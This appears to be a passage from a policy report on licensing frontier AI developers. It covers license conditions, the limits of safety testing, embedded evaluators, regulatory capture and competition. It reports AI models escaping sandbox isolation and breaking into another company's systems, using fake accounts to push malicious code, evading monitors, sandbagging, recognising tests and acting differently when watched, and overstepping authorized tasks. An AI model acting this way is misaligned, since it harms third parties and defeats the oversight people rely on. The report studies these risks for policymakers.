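The timing of the developer's submission also matters. If the agency reviews Alder's model after training but before internal use, Alder has already spent the money, so it plans a smaller run in case the agency refuses, as in the 64% example. If the agency reviews the plan before training, a refusal saves Alder the cost of the run. A fixed chance of refusal then doesn't change the best size for the runs the agency approves, but one planned run in four never happens. Alder would plan smaller runs only if the agency refused large ones more often.

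Reviewers have much better evidence after a model is trained, and OpenAI already reviews its own models at that stage. It describes "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for Astra and similar models. Alignment here means how reliably a model does what its developer intends. A licensing agency could require the same evaluation and check the result itself.

The simplest safety case is that a model is too weak to be dangerous. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, originally let some developers claim an exemption for such models before training them. *Thoughts on SB 1047* criticized the removal of that exemption, saying it would probably make compliance much more expensive without improving safety. Developers could still have argued that a model was too weak to be dangerous, but proving it would have taken more work. A company training the most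 capable model in the world could not honestly rely on this argument for long, and would then have to show that its safeguards work.

### Fresh approval for each major update

Requiring approval for every major update would change how often Alder updates its models. Suppose each release costs a fixed amount f, including the review, and that improvements accumulate at a steady rate between releases. Each month, Alder loses h for every month's worth of improvement it has not yet released. If it releases an update every T months, the average monthly cost is

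f/T + hT/2, which is lowest when T = √(2f/h).

For example, if f is $2 million and h is $1 million, Alder should release an update every two months. If licensing raises f to $8 million, the best interval is four months. A fixed cost per review therefore affects development, because it leads Alder to save its improvements for fewer and larger updates. This could be worse for safety, because a large jump in capability is harder to predict and test than a small one.

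Approving planned changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices, would reduce this problem. Federal law has allowed this since December 2022 through predetermined change control plans. FDA guidance calls for each plan to describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Under such a plan, a company could retrain its software for reading heart scans on images from a new scanner, provided the software's accuracy stayed above an agreed level.

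Alder could agree on a similar plan for routine changes to its model. The plan might let Alder fix factual errors, improve the model's writing or reduce unnecessary refusals, as long as the model's scores on hacking and biology tests stayed below set limits. To catch gradual drift, the plan should require Alder to compare each version with the one the agency originally reviewed.

The company could still improve its product outside the plan by changing the software around the model. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning let OpenAI improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A license that defined an update by the amount of extra training would miss many of these improvements, but one that covered every change in performance would overwhelm the agency with applications.

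### Liability insurance

Required insurance would affect training only if riskier models cost more to insure. A flat annual premium is part of F and doesn't change which training run is best for Alder. If the premium rose with the model's capability and fell with better safeguards, Alder would have a reason to train a smaller or safer model, and the insurer would take on part of the regulator's role.

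Nuclear power provides the main precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a large reactor must carry private insurance, currently about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more than that, all reactor owners contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. The act also caps the industry's liability, so premiums and contributions don't reflect the full cost of the worst possible accident.

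An AI insurance requirement could easily have the same weakness. Insurers have no record of catastrophic AI accidents on which to base a price, and they would insist on capping their payouts. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could also set up its own insurer and pay premiums to itself. Insurance would probably change how developers handle common, moderately expensive failures much sooner than it changed their largest training runs.

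### SAFE's limits on the growth of capabilities

The SAFE AI Act draft tries more clearly than any other federal bill to regulate training itself. It would let CAISI require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development, as quoted by Hashim and colleagues, who call it the first bill to deal directly with "pacing". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction produce AI above a specified capability level.

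A limit on inputs is the most direct condition, because Alder would have to obey it however much profit it expected from a larger model. The limit could apply to computing power, money, data or AI researchers' work. Computing power would be the easiest to check before a training run starts.

The wording seems to let the company choose the number first. If Alder planned to increase its training compute fourfold in a year, it could set a tenfold bound, which would not constrain it. CAISI would need the power to reject a loose bound or set a stricter one, or the clause would be little more than another published framework.

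Suppose CAISI let compute only double each year, instead of quadrupling as it does now. In two years, Alder's largest run would grow from 3 × 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^27 operations instead of 4.8 × 10^27. But better algorithms would offset part of the difference. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a figure chosen for illustration, effective compute would still grow sixfold a year, compared with twelvefold without the limit. It would double every 4.6 months instead of every 3.3 months. Alder could restore the old pace if its algorithms became six times as efficient each year.

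If the limit covered only the largest training run, Alder could use its spare chips for experiments that produce better algorithms. A limit on all of Alder's research computing would slow both the run and the experiments, but it would be more intrusive, because the agency would have to distinguish research from serving customers on the same machines.

A limit on capabilities would target the danger more directly but be harder to obey, because Alder can measure a model's abilities only after at least some training. For example, METR's time horizon now reaches up to 27 hours for public models. If CAISI allowed it to double every seven months, the limit after six months would be about 49 hours. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the best model would reach 86 hours by then. Its developer would have to stop training partway or leave the model unused for almost six more months.

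Companies would also try to make progress in ways that the license does not measure. Wells Fargo did something similar after the Federal Reserve punished it for mistreating customers by capping its total assets from 2018 to 2025 at their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. The cap kept the bank's assets from growing, while JPMorgan Chase's grew by more than half over the same period. But Wells Fargo adjusted by turning away some large deposits and concentrating on businesses that earned fees without needing many assets. An AI developer with a limit on one benchmark might likewise concentrate on abilities that the benchmark does not measure.

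Most of the act takes effect only after 18 months. If CAISI then measured growth from the level each company had reached, developers would have a strong reason to train the largest models they could before the limit began. The act could prevent this by using an earlier year as the baseline, as the Fed did with Wells Fargo.

The clause leaves all the numbers to CAISI. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how to put it into practice, and warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if nobody develops a better one in time. SAFE addresses part of this complaint by naming things an agency could limit, but one administration could use the clause to impose a tight limit and another could use it to impose none.

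OpenAI has promised to promote compatible international methods for deciding when developers should slow down or stop, and accepts that this could delay more capable models. In October it also promised concrete proposals for pacing, ahead of its November statement on capability thresholds.

### Human oversight of automated AI research

SAFE would also let CAISI require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research and development.

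Such a condition would reduce U, the value of internal use. Unlike a release gate, it would shrink training runs more when internal use provides more of the value. Suppose there is no release gate and required oversight halves U for Alder. In the illustrative model, the best run shrinks by 19% if internal use provides 20% of the value and by 64% if it provides 80%. Oversight would constrain training more as AI took over more of the research.

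Human review also limits how fast research can go. If people must still do a share h of the original work at their own speed, and AI does the rest a times faster, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1/(h + (1 − h)/a).

If people do 10% of the work (h = 10%) and AI does the rest 20 times faster, research goes about seven times faster. With h at 10%, it can never go more than ten times faster, however fast the AI becomes. If people do only 1% of the work and AI is still 20 times faster, research goes about 17 times faster. The condition would hardly affect a company whose researchers already read most of what its models produce, but it would limit how much its research could speed up later.

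There is a precedent in nuclear power, where the NRC requires a licensed operator to be at the controls whenever a reactor is running, even though automatic systems do most of the work. Oversight of AI is harder to inspect, because a person can approve many experiments without understanding them. To make the oversight meaningful, CAISI would have to specify what reviewers must examine and perhaps how long they must spend. Companies would have a strong incentive to hurry reviewers.

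Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan have proposed a much weaker bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published by Whitesides' office, federal evaluators could request a company's figures on how much AI contributes to its development work, including estimates of work done without human review. They would also test directly whether a model can do AI research by itself. The bill would not limit any of this work, so by the test used here it is a reporting duty. But an agency would need such figures to enforce an oversight condition sensibly.

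### Suspending the whole company's license

If the agency licenses the company as well as each model, it can threaten to halt all of the company's work over a single violation. The NRC used a similar power in 1987, when it ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed closed for two years.

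Alder has revenue of $4 billion a year, so a 90-day suspension would cost it almost $1 billion. If skipping a required safety step would save Alder $50 million, but the company thought it had a 10% chance of being suspended for it, the expected cost would be about $100 million and it would follow the rule. If it put the chance at 1%, the expected cost would be only about $10 million, less than it would save by skipping the step.

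The lower estimate might well be realistic. Suspending a leading developer's whole license would be far more disruptive than Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026, and hospitals, banks and government agencies would press the regulator to end the suspension. A company could therefore feel safer from suspension as the economy came to rely on it more.

A threat to impose a smaller penalty is more credible than a threat to revoke a license. After a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the FAA let Boeing keep its production certificate but limited it to 38 MAX aircraft a month. It did not raise the limit until October 2025. An AI agency could similarly bar a company from starting a larger training run but let it keep serving customers, most of whom would be unaffected.

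### Did OpenAI's own gates slow its training?

OpenAI's experience in 2026 is the closest thing to a test of these conditions. During internal cybersecurity evaluations that summer, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some frontier training, including some for Astra, for two weeks while it strengthened isolation and monitoring.

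On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explained that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities.

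Training did slow. OpenAI reports that it resumed smaller-scale work after two weeks but waited longer to resume larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra. It restarted the large frontier run on August 28, after new safety and security requirements were in place, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1. Its September pause, after another agent escaped, added to these delays.

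The effect on capabilities was probably modest. Even if all progress had stopped for two weeks, a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would have been only about 8% lower. OpenAI paused only part of its training, although the longer hold on the large runs may have had a larger effect.

The two-week pause is also weak evidence that a rule changes what developers do. A company whose models had just broken into another business would probably have stopped to repair its systems even without a written framework. The longer delay is better evidence, because OpenAI held back the large runs until they could meet a new standard.

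The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra had a less obvious effect on training. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. On September 28, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Reuters said the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

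OpenAI had already trained GPT-6.1 Astra by then, so the refusal could affect only later training. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a month after the shelved model's planned release, so customers waited somewhat longer, but development seems to have continued. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks but similar scores on most alignment tests. The company may have changed its training to fix the problems in GPT-6.1, but the timing alone doesn't show how much it changed.

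OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, said the company's stricter requirements were slowing its releases. This is credible, since OpenAI loses money and customers when it delays releases. But a company can release models more slowly while still training at full speed, so the August pauses are firmer evidence about training.

OpenAI could also have decided differently, because its *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leaders approve or reject an internal safety group's recommendations. OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. A license condition would apply to the rival as well, and OpenAI's leaders could not waive it.

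Days before OpenAI announced on August 18 that it was pausing some work, Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have been right about its own systems, but because each company was judging itself, the more cautious one risked losing customers to the other. By November, Anthropic's chief executive was also arguing for limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

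The table sorts the conditions by their likely effect on training. Insurance appears twice because its effect depends on how insurers set the price.

| Likely effect | Condition | What it would change | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | Security before training starts | Start date, and size if security raises the cost per operation | Training on less secure machines or abroad |
| Binding | Limits on the growth of inputs | Size of runs | Better algorithms; a loose bound chosen by the company |
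| Binding | Human oversight of automated research | Speed of research and value of internal use | Approval without real review |
| Binding | Fresh approval for each major update | Frequency and size of updates | Many small changes; new software around the model |
| Binding | Insurance priced by risk | Size and safety of models | Caps on liability; self-insurance |
| Binding only if refusals are credible | Capability tests with a stopping rule | Training data, safety training, and whether a run continues | Weak or infrequent testing |
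| Binding only if refusals are credible | Safety case before training or internal use | Whether a run happens, or how large it is | Arguments that the agency cannot check |
| Binding only if refusals are credible | Limits on the growth of capabilities | When a developer may finish or use a model | Progress in abilities that the tests do not measure |
| Binding only if refusals are credible | Suspension of the whole company's license | Compliance with every other condition | Becoming too important to suspend |
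| Paperwork | Reports and published frameworks | Little, unless publicity or customers add pressure | Vague promises |
| Paperwork | Registration | Almost nothing by itself | Rarely worth avoiding |
| Paperwork | Insurance at a flat price | Almost nothing for a large developer | Rarely worth avoiding |

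## Could a regulator tell whether a model is safe enough to license?

A regulator could often tell that a model is dangerous, but it could not yet prove that a highly capable model is safe. Current tests are fairly good at finding dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, but much worse at predicting how a model will behave outside a test. A licensing agency would therefore have to decide on incomplete evidence. The federal body most likely to do the testing also has only a few dozen staff.

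### What the tests can establish

Capability tests measure what a model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it. An evaluator might ask the model to break into a simulated network or plan a laboratory procedure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. A model that succeeds at a task clearly has the ability, but failure is harder to interpret because the evaluators may have given the model poor tools or instructions, or the model may have done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

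Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to make a model do what its developer has tried to prevent. AISI's experts look for a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement, reports that the time they needed rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, though every system they tested could still be bypassed in some way. A regulator could turn this into a pass-or-fail standard, such as resisting a skilled team for 100 hours. But the result would depend partly on the team's skill, so a better team might still get past the safeguards of a model that passed.

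Behavior tests record what a model does when it has a chance to misbehave. An alarming result in 2026 came from a test meant to measure something else. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards Anthropic uses for general release. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

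A regulator could reasonably refuse a license on evidence like that, but a clean record would be much less informative. If a model does nothing wrong in n independent tests, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about

3/n.

A model that passes 1,000 tests without a failure could still fail 3,000 times in a million tasks. Showing that it fails at most once in a billion tasks would take about three billion tests without a failure. One in a billion is the rate the FAA uses for catastrophic failures per flight hour. Aircraft engineers avoid this problem by combining the failure rates of parts they understand, which nobody can yet do for a neural network. These calculations also assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

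### Models that notice the test

That assumption is getting weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports findings from the institute's tests of frontier models before release. In 96% of episodes in one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

The 96% figure measures only how often the model considered whether it was in a test, not how often it concluded that it was or whether it behaved better as a result. The figure also comes from one test of one model, and that model might also raise the question during ordinary work. But AISI did find that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents write down much less of their reasoning once told that a monitor is watching.

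A test is useful only if a dangerous model would probably fail it. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a chance π that a model would behave dangerously in use. A safe model always passes the test, and a dangerous one passes with probability q. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is

πq / (πq + 1 − π).

If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous (π) and a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing the test (q), a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 0.6%. If a dangerous model usually recognizes the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to 9.1%, so the regulator learns almost nothing.

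Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that the two organizations disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test was the reason. Either could raise the score, so a regulator would need other evidence, such as records of how the models behave in real use.

Reading a model's written reasoning can help, but less than it used to. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any steps, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only manage problems that would take such a student about six minutes. A model that can do this might also notice that it is being tested without showing this in its written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's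 findings, concluded that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's assessment of Anthropic's models is the closest thing so far to a licensing review of a model's behavior. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to do harm unnoticed), that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from several other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic listed as one of the report's limitations that models might recognize evaluations more often than the company believed.

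METR gave its verdict on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

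Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. An agency with inspectors could learn more. METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought that by mid-July Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research.

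On this evidence, an agency that required proof of safety would have had to refuse Anthropic's models and probably every rival model of similar ability. An agency that refused licenses only on evidence of danger might have approved them all, and kept approving stronger models until one caused serious harm.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that outsiders can verify companies' safety claims at all yet. She argues that the claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She wants outside investigators to produce much more evidence before anyone writes a standard. This is good scientific advice, but a licensing agency would still have to decide on the applications it received.

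### Deciding without proof

Congress could put the burden of proof on the developer, as licensing laws usually do, which would give companies a strong reason to pay for better tests. But the agency would still have to decide how much evidence is enough, and if it demanded near certainty, licenses for the most capable models might be delayed for years until safety testing improved.

An agency could also use capability as a proxy for danger, licensing models that fall well short of specified abilities and demanding more evidence about the rest. This approach relies on the tests that work best and on the argument METR found most convincing. The agency would need a wide safety margin because evaluators can underestimate a model. METR's November review also shows that a company and its evaluator can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Once the best models have clearly crossed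 it, the proxy no longer helps the agency decide whether to license them.

Finally, the agency could grant a limited license and require monitoring. It might allow a model to serve a few customers for three months, or to work only in an isolated computer system, and extend the license as evidence accumulated. Drug trials similarly expand from small groups to large ones. A limited license would work only if the developer could withdraw access, so it would not suit a model with published weights.

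Licensing would also depend on monitors that work. In the most weakly protected of AISI's simulated environments, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without safeguards escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of its episodes. The monitor had access to the model's actions but not its reasoning, and it detected nearly all the escapes that required the most complex steps. A license that required strict isolation would therefore make monitoring more reliable too.

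Combining all three is probably the most workable approach. A capability threshold would determine which models needed close review, those models would get limited licenses, and the developer would have to justify each extension. The agency would still approve some dangerous models, but it would be more likely to discover the danger while few people were using them.

### Who would do the testing?

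CAISI, the obvious federal candidate, is far smaller than the three older agencies. The figures are approximate and come from the 2025 and 2026 budget years.

| Agency | Staff | Annual budget |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | A few dozen | About $10 million |
| NRC | More than 2,500 | Almost $1 billion |
| FDA | More than 15,000 | About $7 billion |
| FAA | About 45,000, mostly in air traffic control | More than $20 billion |

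CAISI wouldn't need thousands of people, but its annual funding is less than the FDA charges for three new drug applications. It would also have to hire from the same small group of experts as the companies it tested. Britain has invested more, and its AISI calls itself the world's largest government team doing AI safety and security research.

Even a large government team can become a bottleneck. After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests while it tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that most testing could resume, almost two months after the institute reported the incident. If a license had required those tests, every applicant would have had to wait for them to resume.

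The bills of 2026 differ in how they divide the work between government evaluators and private auditors. The companies have started inviting in outside evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model.

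Anthropic has given outsiders the broadest access so far. Six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

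Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI in September, but the agreements OpenAI announced on November 16 are narrower. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve safety. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

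In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes its access to OpenAI as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, which a check required only before public release would miss. It cannot publish its results for that model, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

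| | Access | Independence | Who pays | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government evaluators | Voluntary now, but Congress could make it compulsory | Independent of developers, but answerable to the president | Taxpayers, or developers through compulsory fees | A few dozen at CAISI |
| Licensed private auditors | Set by law | The government could revoke an auditor's license, but developers might choose lenient auditors | Developers | None licensed under federal law yet |
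| Embedded evaluators | The deepest so far at Anthropic; narrower at OpenAI | They write their own reports, but the company controls access and can redact | Varies; Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Six from METR at Anthropic; six from Apollo at OpenAI |

Embedded evaluators would give a licensing agency useful evidence, but they cannot replace it because they have no power to refuse anything. The draft SAFE AI Act would combine the two by putting government evaluators inside the companies.

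### Would the industry capture its regulator?

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal result, because a company gains or loses a great deal from each decision while an ordinary voter barely notices. Capture can happen without corruption if officials rely on the industry for information or hope to work there later.

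AI evaluation is unusually vulnerable to this. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges suggests that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors. OpenAI also gets to approve the individual Transluce staff who will assess it. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

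Evaluators' actual conduct is more reassuring. Jurkovic and colleagues severely criticized Anthropic's report even though the company could have vetoed their review, and Anthropic made no redactions. Staff also move from companies to evaluators. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced that he was joining METR because he believed the companies were imposing unprecedented risks on society. An agency that excluded everyone with such ties would have few people who understood the models, and might rely more on what the companies told it.

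But METR's criticism did not delay any of Anthropic's products. An evaluator whose report could block a release worth billions of dollars would face much more pressure, as Boeing's employees did when they made safety findings for the FAA. METR's staff have shown that they can be candid, but not yet under that kind of pressure.

Auditors also have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them, because strict auditors lose customers. A compulsory fee paid to the government, like the FDA's user fees, would avoid this, because developers could not take their money elsewhere. Barring agency staff from moving straight to a developer would also help, but would make hiring harder for the agency.

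Cotra proposes publishing the evidence so that outside scientists can judge whether the evaluators did a good job. Companies have good reason to resist, since publication could help their rivals. Anthropic told METR that its redactions to the October assessment were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". An agency could read that material without publishing it, but the public would then have to trust the agency's judgment. Sharing the unredacted evidence with a second group of evaluators, chosen by neither the agency nor the company, would give the public some check on that judgment without helping rival developers.

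## Would licensing slow the leading developer or mainly its followers?

Licensing would probably reduce the leading American developers' lead in the market if it exempted small companies and did not cover models downloaded from abroad. If it applied equally to every developer, it would more likely protect the leaders, because small companies find compliance hardest to afford. A review can also delay better models without changing which company is ahead, for example by holding up every company for three months.

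### Why licensing might protect the leader

Much of the cost of a license is fixed. Suppose lawyers, testers and secure facilities cost every applicant $50 million a year. That would be 1.25% of revenue for Alder, the imaginary developer with revenue of $4 billion, but 50% for a startup with revenue of $100 million. Waiting is also harder for the startup. If it spends $20 million a month and has nothing else to sell, a three-month review uses up $60 million of its investors' money. Many startups might never apply, which would leave Alder with fewer rivals. Critics in 2023 accused OpenAI of wanting licenses for this reason.

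The best evidence comes from the drug industry. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, estimated how FDA rules affected American companies with large and small research budgets. Like Grabowski and colleagues, Thomas used British productivity trends to separate the effect of the rules from other causes. Research productivity fell moderately at the largest companies, while the losses at smaller companies were "devastating". The largest companies apparently benefited overall, because the sales they gained from weaker competition outweighed their lost productivity.

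Small companies remained in the drug industry, however. Biotech startups now discover many new drugs and often sell them to larger companies that can pay for the late trials. Licensing might push AI startups into similar deals with companies like Alder.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares established types of medical device for which the FDA relaxed its rules with others for which it did not. Relaxing the rules brought in new companies and led to more and better inventions, especially from smaller and less experienced firms. Severe injuries and other serious events did not increase. The safety finding is weak evidence about frontier AI, because the FDA already understood these devices well. The finding about small firms is more relevant, since it depends on the cost of approval.

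Customers can also favor large companies when a new law makes them nervous. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that regulators began enforcing in May 2018. They scanned more than 27,000 websites through that year and recorded which outside companies supplied each site's advertising, visitor statistics and other technology. Within a week of enforcement starting, the sites had cut 15% of their ties to suppliers. The sites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, such as Google and Facebook, so the market became 17% more concentrated.

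By the end of 2018 both effects had faded, except in advertising, where the market was still 6.3% more concentrated than before the law. It is unclear why they faded. Regulators issued few fines that year, so websites may have learned that they could take the law less seriously, and they had already been adding suppliers for years before it. Companies would find an AI license much harder to ignore, so its effect on concentration might last longer.

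A license could help some small companies, but only those that can afford to apply. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared medical devices in Europe with those in the United States, where testing requirements are stricter. They found signs that buyers learned something valuable from the American tests, although testing also makes entering the market slower and more expensive. Similarly, a hospital that had never heard of a startup might trust its model more if the model had passed the same review as Alder's.

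### Why the leader might lose ground

The leading developer reaches each new capability first, so it is the first to ask the agency for permission. If Alder trains the first model that can carry out a major cyberattack by itself, Alder has to wait while the agency works out what evidence to require. A company that applies six months later can read the decision and copy the application.

The economist Ariel Stern found this pattern in medical devices approved from 1977 to 2007. The first device of a new type spent 34% longer in review than the next one, a difference of 7.2 months (Stern 2017, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*). The extra wait cost the first company more than 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market. It also took up 16–21% of the company's period of market exclusivity, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the costs and opportunities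 of medical tech regulation*.

The first devices of a type seem to have faced longer reviews mainly because the requirements were unsettled. Reviews went faster when the FDA had published objective guidelines for that type of device, and the novelty of the technology had little to do with the delay. Earlier studies had found the opposite pattern in drugs, where the first company gets through review faster than those that follow. Stern's explanation, reported in FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, is that drugs are fairly similar to each other and the FDA has regulated them for decades, while devices vary much more.

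Frontier AI is currently closer to devices, because it has few accepted tests and no settled standards. Air taxis had the same problem. Joby began certification in 2018, the year Archer was founded, but the FAA published final criteria for the two companies only two months apart. Joby therefore lost most of its head start with the regulator. If an AI agency published detailed standards before the first application arrived, the leader would lose much less time.

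The informal reviews of June 2026 also fit Stern's pattern. Anthropic, whose models first alarmed officials, faced a longer and stricter restriction than OpenAI. This evidence is weak because it involves only two companies and the administration was already fighting with one of them.

The pioneer can also be a small company. The Smith School of Business reports that financially constrained companies were 25–52% less common among the pioneers in Stern's data. A startup that reached a new capability before Alder would have to pay to educate the agency from a much smaller budget, so unsettled rules might protect Alder from its most inventive rivals.

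### A six-month lead and a three-month review

Suppose Alder finishes a model at month 0 and a rival, Birch, finishes an equally capable one at month 6. If Alder's review takes a months and Birch's takes b months, the gap between their releases is

6 + b − a.

The gap changes only if one review takes longer than the other. The table counts months from the day Alder finishes its model.

| Case | Alder releases | Birch releases | Gap in months |
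|---|---|---|---|
| No license | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Each review takes three months | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Birch falls below the threshold | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Birch's review takes one month, because Alder's settled the rules | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Birch's review takes five months, because it has little money for testing | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| Birch is abroad or publishes its weights, and the license does not reach it | 3 | 6 | 3 |
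| Alder released its model before the law took effect | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Whenever Alder needs a review, the public first gets a model this capable at month 3 instead of month 0. How the rules treat Birch affects only how long Alder has the market to itself, unless Alder's review takes longer than its lead. If Alder's review took nine months and Birch were exempt, Birch would release its model at month 6, three months before Alder.

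Birch could fall below a compute threshold even if its model is as capable as Alder's. It trains later, so it can use better algorithms and need fewer operations. It might also train on the answers of Alder's released model, which is called distillation. But a follower that relies on distillation has to wait for the leader's release. If Alder's three-month delay also held Birch up by three months, Birch would finish at month 9 and the gap would return to six months, even though Birch needed no license.

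These figures describe releases. Under a release gate, Alder can use its model internally from month 0 in every case, so its technical lead over Birch stays at six months.

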